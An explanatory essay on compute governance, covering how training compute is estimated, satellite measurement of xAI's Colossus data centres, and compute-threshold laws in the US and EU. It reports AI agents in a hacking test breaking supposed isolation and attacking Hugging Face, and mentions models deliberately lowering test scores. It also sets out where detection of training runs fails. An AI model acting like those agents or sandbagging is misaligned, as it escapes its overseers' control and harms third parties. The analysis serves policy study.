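# Whether the data and computing power that AI training needs make dangerous AI visible and governable

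## The argument that large training runs can be seen and controlled

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware that supplies its computing power, or "compute". Developers train today's most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which takes buildings, electricity, suppliers and a great deal of money. Some people who worry about dangerous AI find this reassuring, because if only an industrial-scale effort can produce a system able to do serious harm, a government can find that effort and halt it if necessary. The fullest statement of this argument is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a report by nineteen researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities.

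This argument is reassuring only as long as machines need far more data than people do to become competent. Training a machine that learned as efficiently as a person might not take an industrial-scale effort.

### Training runs and FLOP

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the output is initially noise. The developer feeds in text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, has the network predict each next token, measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. A training run repeats this process over trillions of tokens. Developers usually then fine-tune the model with a much smaller amount of training. Users then run the model to get answers, which is called inference.

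The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A total in FLOP gives the size of a training run, while FLOP per second gives the speed of a chip. For language models a short formula gives a good estimate of the total:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) credits the formula to Kaplan and colleagues (2020). *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, derives it by counting operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to correct the parameters takes another 4 FLOP, for a total of 6. If a developer goes through the same text several times, the result must be multiplied by the number of passes. Many recent models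 are "mixtures of experts", in which only part of the network works on any one token, and for these N counts only the active parameters.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, reports a model, V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and a training text of 33 trillion tokens. That gives

C ≈ 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

The true total is somewhat higher, because the formula leaves out later fine-tuning and some operations whose number grows with the length of the text. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent of peak, according to Epoch AI. At 30 per cent, the run would take about 380,000 chip-days on H100s, though DeepSeek may have used other chips. That is 3,800 chips for a hundred days, or one eight-chip server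 for 130 years.

### Two kinds of efficiency

A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that many words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report on a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimates that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve. If a token counts as three quarters of a word, DeepSeek's training text is between 300,000 and a million times as large. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) assumes a higher figure of 30,000 words a day and treats a token as a word. On those assumptions, a child would need some three million years to hear as many words as the training text contains. Estimates of what children hear differ several times over, but that difference is small compared with the gap between children and the model.

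Children also seem to get better at learning as they go. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a growth model to vocabulary records of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. In the model, an exponent of 1 means each further hour of speech helps as much as the one before, and a higher exponent means it helps more. The children's average exponent was between 10.6 and 13.3, depending on the dataset. The exponent stayed around 1 for small language models that Frank trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Frank says the result is based on parents' reports and statistical fit, so it describes the difference without explaining it.

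All of this concerns data efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Compute efficiency is how little training compute it needs, and a learner can improve on one without improving on the other. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, slightly more than V4-Pro, but *UberWeb* (2026) puts its training compute at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of V4-Pro's. V4-Pro would have needed 33 times the compute on the same text if it had used all its parameters for every token, though such a model would presumably have been better too. A learner that needs only a thousandth of the text might have to go over it a thousand times, in which case it would save no compute.

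The governance argument depends on compute, because inspectors can look for chips and electricity use. Children show that language can be learned from much less text than AI models are trained on, but this proves less than it appears to. It leaves open how much computation a child's brain uses to learn from that text, which has to be estimated separately and with far less certainty.

### Five premises

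Spelled out, the argument needs five things to be true:

1. Dangerous competence requires a very large amount of training compute.
2. Training on that scale requires many specialised chips.
3. Outsiders can detect such collections of chips.
4. Those who detect a training run can stop it or steer it.
5. The compute requirement stays high for long enough to matter.

Premises 1 to 3 concern visibility, or whether an outsider can learn that a training run exists, how large it is and who runs it. Premise 4 concerns leverage, or whether the outsider can intervene, and premise 5 concerns durability.

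Sastry and colleagues link compute to competence mainly through scaling laws, the regularities by which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and compute. They also note that developers keep buying more compute. The amount behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. This is good evidence that the best general models take enormous compute, but weaker evidence that dangerous models must. Scaling laws predict average error much better than they predict any particular ability, and specialised systems can need far less compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took less than 10^23 FLOP, about two orders of magnitude below GPT-4. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance would not reliably reach a harmful model of that kind.

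Although the harm comes from use, the usual argument for monitoring training is that it is the only stage at which the thing to be controlled is large. Barnett (2026) gives figures for this in *The Closing Window*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a copy runs on a few. The parameters of the largest open models fit into about one terabyte, so once a model exists, its developer cannot prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted.

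Controlling large training runs is as much a political problem as a technical one. Barnett expects an international limit to need credible deterrence, including military force in the extreme case. He considers it a major obstacle that countries may refuse inspections, especially at military sites. But he notes that under the START arms treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

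### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. Their ratings, which are their own judgement, put compute high on all four counts and data, algorithms and human talent high on none.

Large AI clusters are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips that Amazon announced in 2023 draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The buildings cover the area of several football fields, need permits and a large power supply, and can cost billions of dollars. The authors concede that an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, though nobody had yet demonstrated this with an AI supercomputer. A bigger problem is that finding the building does not reveal what its computers are doing. Most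 large data centres hold general-purpose machines, and an outsider needs the operator's records or some monitoring of the chips to learn whether a training run is under way. Detection also depends on the chips being in one place. In 2024 the authors called training across great numbers of scattered consumer chips technically infeasible, but by 2026 Barnett could cite methods for efficient distributed training published by frontier companies and smaller groups.

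Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and that a chip busy with one job cannot do another. Published data and algorithms have neither feature. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Most AI developers rent their chips, so cloud companies hold part of the leverage. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that these companies secure models against theft, keep records, verify what customers do, and act against customers who break the rules. Sastry and colleagues list smuggling, chips that fall outside the controls, and rented access as ways around exclusion. Over a longer period, exclusion also gives a country reason to build its own supply chain that those who excluded it can't control.

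Laws can apply above a fixed amount of training compute, as some do, because compute can be measured. An inspector can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth. Talent has no such unit. However, the amount of training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and cheap changes after training can make it misleading. Researchers used $200 and one chip to remove the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, a model whose parameters Meta had published. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning typically takes under 1 per cent of the original compute, and that longer inference can alter a model's risk without extra training.

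Some steps in the chip supply chain depend on very few firms. The Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines used to produce the most advanced ones, and Nvidia designed over 90 per cent of data-centre graphics chips. These figures date from 2020 to about 2023, but Barnett still described the chain as extremely concentrated in August 2026. He thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold. Sastry and colleagues say the concentration may not last, and they mention the worry that export controls speed up China's efforts to do without foreign suppliers.

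The paper acknowledges that better algorithms, cheaper chips and decentralised training make a given level of performance "somewhat less governable" each year. But it argues that what matters may be how a model performs relative to others. As long as more compute produces a better model, the best models will come from a few very large developers, whom governments can regulate, even while older capabilities spread. This argument works for dangers that come from being ahead of everyone else. It is much weaker for a danger that begins at a fixed level of capability, such as competent help in making a pathogen. Once many people can afford to train a model at that level, a better model elsewhere helps only if somebody can use it for defence.

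### The safety margin

The five premises come together in one ratio, the safety margin:

M = C_needed / C_free

C_needed is the training compute that a dangerous capability requires, and C_free is the compute an actor could use without anyone noticing or stopping it. If C_needed is greater than C_free, the actor cannot develop the capability without exposing itself to intervention. Otherwise, this protection is gone.

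Suppose, for illustration, that a capability needs 10^27 FLOP and a group can use 10^24 undisturbed, so the margin M is 1,000. A method that cuts the requirement tenfold cuts the margin to 100, even if laws stay the same and nobody smuggles chips. If the requirement falls by a factor g every year, the margin lasts log M / log g years. Barnett cites estimates of g between 3 and 60, so the rate is poorly known. A thousandfold margin lasts 6.3 years at the low end and 1.7 at the high end. Making the initial margin ten times larger adds only about two years at the slow rate and seven months at the fast one.

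C_free changes too. Around 2023, the amount of computation a dollar buys was doubling every two to two and a half years. For a group with a fixed budget, a two-year doubling shortens the 6.3 years to 4.8. Smuggling and distributed training also increase C_free. C_free includes compute that others can see but cannot stop. If a government owns 100,000 chips and admits no inspectors, its C_free is whatever those chips can do, and satellite photographs of the site do not increase the margin. The margin therefore differs between actors, as it does between a general model and a narrow biological one.

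Ten cases test these premises, including a giant data centre in Memphis, laws based on FLOP counts, the human brain, DeepSeek's models and a draft treaty. They bear on how large the margin is, how fast better learning methods reduce it, and how useful it is to see a training run without being able to stop it.

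## The Colossus data centres in Memphis: what an outsider can see

Colossus is a pair of data centres that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) says work on the first began in April 2024, when builders added a road at a former Electrolux factory. By September the building held 100,000 H100 chips. By February 2025 it held 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, a version with more memory, and Epoch AI puts the power capacity for its computers at 278 megawatts (MW). A site report by Cleanview, a company that sells energy data, says xAI was seeking a total of 300 MW from the local utility that spring (*Colossus 1 & 2*).

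Work on Colossus 2 began in February 2025. By June 2026 it had 946 MW of power capacity and chips equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, at an estimated cost of $35.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. An Amazon site in New Carlisle overtook it in October with 1,037 MW, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Colossus 2 second in early November. A newer edition of Epoch AI's database lists Colossus 2 first again, with 1,246 MW. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, has bought xAI, which is now called SpaceXAI.

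The two Colossus sites should be among the easiest AI data centres for outsiders to detect, because local governments in the United States publish permits and Musk has posted about both sites repeatedly.

### How outsiders measure the sites

Epoch AI learns of most data centres from news reports and company announcements, then studies them in satellite images, permits and company documents. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation help to tell an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in the images. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are good enough to follow land clearing and construction. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images in which a pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. These cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre,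 according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so a small research group can afford them. Video and thermal images from drones help to establish whether a site is running. Air-quality permits give the number of generators and the capacity of each.

Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the cooling equipment gives a good idea of the power use. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of a cooling unit from its type, its size and its fans, and then calculates

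IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing hardware, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit gives almost exactly the same figure.

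If the number and type of chips are known, Epoch AI can use a more reliable formula:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

SpaceX, which owns Colossus 2, reported three blocks of chips there, of about 210, 220 and over 400 MW, in its S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public. These add up to about 830 MW, and multiplying by 1.14 to cover other computing equipment gives 946 MW. Epoch AI checked this against images of the site. The visible cooling equipment would support about 850 MW of IT power, and the gas turbines about 900 MW. The well-known figure for Colossus 2 therefore comes from the company's own numbers, and outsiders could confirm it to within about 10 per cent.

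Satellite images can also conflict with an owner's claims. In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, or 1,000 MW. Epoch AI published a satellite image showing only about 350 MW of cooling at the site, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The Federation of American Scientists found discrepancies between official timelines and visible construction in Memphis and at a site in the United Arab Emirates.

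Epoch AI believes that 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For Colossus 2, that would mean a range of 680 to 1,320 MW. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that Epoch AI's cooling model could be off by a factor of two. In practice, its results have fallen between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference values, but Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those values. Misidentifying cooling equipment can also cause large errors. Analysts once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

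Computing capacity is harder to estimate than power because outsiders can't see the chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000 because it had changed its assumption about the mix of chips, according to its *AI data centers updates*. Its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. An inspector who relied on images alone would have identified the building and estimated its power correctly, but been wrong about its computing capacity by almost a factor of two.

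Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 78 per cent. Most of the rest is probably not secret. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and has had trouble covering many of those below 100 MW, which together could hold a great deal of capacity. Some large buildings are also hard to assess from above. A standard Amazon data centre has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

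### From a site to a training run

An outsider who knows the number of chips can calculate the largest training run that a site could carry out. If n chips with a peak speed of s FLOP per second work for t seconds and achieve a fraction u of their peak, the training compute is

C = n × s × u × t

Colossus 1 held 200,000 chips in early 2025. The H100's peak for 16-bit numbers is about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 per cent of that peak, the 200,000 chips would together perform 8 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or 6.9 × 10^24 a day. They would finish a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro run, in 3 days, and a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 72 days.

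The same formula gives the smallest site that could finish a given run in a given time. In 100 days, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Colossus 1 had 1.4 kilowatts of IT power per chip by Epoch AI's figure. Dividing the round figure of 300 MW by 200,000 chips gives 1.5. The requirements below assume 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

| Training compute | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
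| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 43 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4.3 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.43 MW |

How much of this table an outsider could see depends on how large a site must be to look different from other buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit for satellites at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s at one kilowatt each. A site of that size has an unusually large cooling plant for such a small building. The paper's main evidence is a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

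Ten thousand chips perform 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A satellite survey should therefore find the site of a 10^26 FLOP training run, but would quite likely miss the site of a 10^25 run and almost certainly miss the site of a 10^24 run. V4-Pro's training run used about 10^25 FLOP, so it would have fitted into a building that a survey might well miss, though a developer also needs chips for experiments and failed runs.

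Electricity records do not help much with smaller sites either. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough that inspectors could conceivably check them all. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary commercial customers have a similar load.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the 10 MW limit comes from a single piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better. Sales records, informers and whistleblowers can also lead to a site that looks ordinary from above. But the limit applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult.

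The table also overstates how much power a run needs on newer hardware. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which doubles the peak speed of each chip, and Colossus 2 needs only 0.85 kilowatts for the equivalent of one H100. With both changes, and if the chips still achieve 40 per cent of their peak, a 10^26 run needs about 12 MW instead of 43, which is barely above the limit for satellite detection. An owner can halve the number of chips again by training for 200 days, or spread them over several buildings. This is one reason why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips from the factory onwards over searching for secret data centres.

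The largest sites are becoming easier to see. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened, and its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months. Outsiders can therefore expect to keep finding the places where companies could train the most powerful models. This helps little with dangers that begin at a fixed level of capability.

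### What the images leave out

In May 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) puts the deal at over 220,000 chips and more than 300 MW. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic had started using the site by June. But in the satellite image of 15 June, its analysts found no major changes since February except some solar panels next to the building. Outsiders knew that one AI company had replaced another, presumably with different models and plans for them, only because the companies had announced it.

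Several companies share Colossus 2. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes programming tools. *xAI's Colossus Cluster* (measuredai, 2026) reports that Cursor used the site for part of the training of its Composer model, and that a start-up called Reflection AI has rented chips there. The formula above gives the site a maximum of 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, but a single training run may use far less, because the tenants may be training several models at once or using much of the capacity to answer users' requests. Data centres also typically draw only 60 to 80 per cent of their available power, according to Epoch AI. For some other sites, its database marks the user as "speculative", because companies often keep their rental agreements secret.

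Measuring a site's electricity use more closely would probably not show what the site is used for. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell from power consumption what kind of work chips are doing if a well-resourced state wanted to disguise it. They think inspectors would have a better chance if they could enter the building or temporarily access the code, but the owner would have to permit either.

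Outsiders can see even less of what a model is used for. In June 2026, the US Justice Department told a court that the military had used a version of Grok, xAI's model, in its operations in Iran. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that the Pentagon used it for targeting and intelligence, according to a Pentagon official. Satellite images of Memphis could not have shown this. They also cannot show whether a model being trained there will be able to write malicious software or help someone make a pathogen, because finding that out requires testing the model.

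Even the company that runs an AI model can be slow to notice what the model does. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in an independent investigation that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had thought they were isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

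Although OpenAI had set up the test, it took a week after the attack ended to recognise its own part in it. A complete list of OpenAI's data centres and chips would not have helped an outsider recognise this sooner. The incident also happened during inference, so a complete record of training runs would not have included it. After an incident, a list of data centres and chips does help investigators work out which companies could have run so many agents.

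### The dispute over the gas turbines

Power supply is the only part of the Colossus sites that outsiders have tried to challenge. Utilities had told Musk's team that a sufficient grid connection would take years, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. Aerial photographs of Colossus 1 showed as many as 35 of them. The county health department approved up to 15 on 2 July 2025, and the civil rights organisation NAACP and a local group appealed against the permit, as Asianet Newsable reported in *Elon Musk's xAI Under Fire In Memphis Over Gas Emissions* (2025). xAI removed the other 20, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

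Visibility seems to have helped get the turbines removed, but xAI also needed them less by then. Cleanview links their removal to the completion of new substations, which brought the site 300 MW from the grid. The dispute did not reduce the amount of computing at Colossus 1, which rose from 200,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 276,000 that July. It dipped while xAI replaced its cooling equipment, but was back at the July level in November.

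xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 about a mile away in Southaven, across the state line in Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests that it may have hoped for faster approval there. The state regulator decided that the turbines needed no permit, because they were temporary and stood on trailers. The federal Environmental Protection Agency took the opposite view in January 2026, and the NAACP sued in April. Its complaint counted at least 27 turbines. The regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview found 59 in satellite images from mid-May. By October there were 69, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). Everyone involved could follow the growth of the power plant almost month by month, and it went on growing. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the computing capacity of Colossus 2 quadrupled.

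The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the data centre was a matter of national security. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. On 30 October she also rejected the company's own motion to dismiss and ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" exempt from permits, as The Vanguard USA reported in *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). The company had said in August that it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted power plant. The replacement could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026), and the state regulator has meanwhile given some of the turbines another five months.

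Photographs helped the plaintiffs make their case, but they can sue because the Clean Air Act lets citizens take a polluter to court even if the government objects. An outsider who objected to a data centre in another country would usually have no such law to use. In Memphis, an order to switch off the turbines could halt whatever the tenants are training, because Colossus 2 had no grid power as of May 2026 and xAI told the court that its data centres "cannot currently function" without the turbines. The court would base that order on air pollution and permits, however dangerous the models were. The NAACP has asked for a preliminary injunction, but the judge had not ruled on it by the end of October.

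## Laws that apply above a fixed amount of training compute

A court order halting the computers at Colossus 2 would be based on the exhaust from their turbines, but a few newer laws deal with the AI models themselves. Each applies to models trained with more than a fixed number of FLOP, known as a compute threshold, and mostly requires developers to provide information. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The US federal government and three states set theirs at 10^26, which roughly 29,000 H100 chips would take a hundred days to reach.

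### The US executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, introduced the first compute threshold anywhere, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. A company that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to, had to notify the federal government, describe how it protected the model's parameters against theft, and share the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. The order did not require red-teaming, but Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, expected the reporting duty to push companies into it, since a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

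For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations. A separate rule covered cloud companies with clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to revise these thresholds regularly.

By July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) identifies his own order of 2 June 2026 as Executive Order 14409. That order contains no compute number. It sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

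Members of Congress introduced two bills in July 2026 (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). The Frontier Act would require independent evaluations and incident reports, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Neither had become law by late November (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). Democrats won both houses that month, but Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may still move faster than Congress (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

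### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The model's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a provider may argue from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of business users.

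Whether DeepSeek's V4-Pro exceeds the EU threshold can depend on how compute is counted. Its main training run used an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3 per cent below the threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only that run, but a recital of the Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent, which would leave V4-Pro just below the threshold. If it added 14 per cent, the highest figure Heim and Koessler give for any model except a small robotics one, V4-Pro would be above the threshold.

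These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked some of the most advanced developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring. The other asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, where the duties apply to all general-purpose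 models regardless of compute.

Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026, just before these powers took effect. The duty to report serious incidents already applied. But Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

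The Commission can change the threshold without a new law and, as Pinsent Masons points out, must do so when the state of the art requires it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. The threshold was still 10^25 in July.

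### California, New York and Illinois

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, its first bill with a compute threshold, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), every covered developer must publish a transparency report, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger.

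Developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any of these developers.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, though many of its duties begin in 2028. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that the law has the same revenue test as California's, a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting most incidents, and penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. From 2028, large developers must also hire independent auditors every year and send the reports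 to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. New York's RAISE Act, which also uses the 10^26 threshold, takes effect in January 2027. Each of the three laws applies to developers based anywhere if people in that state can use their models.

None of these rules gives the authorities an independent way to measure a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the US, the EU and the UK all relied on the developers' own figures. The Illinois audits come closest to an outside check, but the developer hires the auditor, so a company that concealed a run large enough to bring it under the law would presumably not hire one.

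### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer has to reserve chips and money long before training starts, so it knows roughly how many operations (FLOP) it will use. Duties such as protecting the model against theft can therefore begin before the model exists. After training, a cloud company can confirm the amount from its own records without seeing the training data or the model's design. Cost also rises with compute. Under assumptions about rental prices that Heim and Koessler call rather optimistic, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million and a run of 10^25 about $7 million, so a threshold in this range spares universities and most start-ups.

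Alternatives to a compute threshold measure danger more directly but are harder to use. Tests for dangerous capabilities require a model that is at least partly trained. They can show that a model has a capability but can hardly prove that it lacks one, and a developer or even the model itself may deliberately lower the results. The number of users is known only after release.

Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because the two are linked only through a chain of loose correlations. Compute correlates with a model's prediction error, the error with its capabilities, and the capabilities with risk. They conclude that crossing a compute threshold should trigger mostly notification and testing, and that the test results should decide what else a developer has to do. EU law already treats online platforms in a similar way. A platform with 45 million monthly users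 has to assess its risks, but reaching that number is not treated as proof that the platform is dangerous.

### Hooker's objection and the replies

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, thinks compute is too poor a guide even for this. Her central claim in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker 2024) is that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Better data, fine-tuning and the use of tools all improve a model with little extra training compute. She gives examples of small models outperforming much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of its parameters. Scaling laws are little help in predicting the particular abilities that regulators worry about. She writes that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number.

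She also finds the rules too vague about what to count. A product may combine several models, each below the threshold, and it is unclear whether their FLOP should be added together.

Her point about the missing justification is hard to answer, but the examples of small models are weaker evidence. They compare models by parameter count, and a small model can use as much training compute as a large one if its developer trains it on more text. The models in the examples are also well below the frontier. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the veto of SB 1047, replies that the most capable language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute. If nobody knows what the next generation can do, regulators should test that generation first, and they can identify it by its training compute. Without a threshold, they would have to test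 every new model, wasting effort and hurting the start-ups that critics want to protect.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* adds that how much a badly placed threshold matters depends on what the law requires. A rule that forbids the release of a model needs a careful measure of risk, but if a rule only requires registration, a badly placed threshold means that some companies fill in forms unnecessarily.

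A handful of models now exceed the US threshold of 10^26 operations, so Hooker's complaint that it applied to no existing model is out of date. Her worry about capable models below the threshold has become more serious. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argues that a model below the threshold may match one above it if its user spends more compute on inference, and training on another model's outputs can also reduce the training compute needed. Transformer suggests counting other kinds of compute too, or covering any model as capable as those above the threshold, as versions of SB 1047 did. The second option would in principle cover capable models below the threshold, but someone would have to test models to identify them, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

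Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* makes a different criticism, that thresholds give developers another reason to find methods that need less compute. This is true, but the effect is probably small, because a developer close to 10^26 FLOP can already save tens of millions of dollars by using less, which is worth more than avoiding a transparency report.

### The trouble with a fixed number

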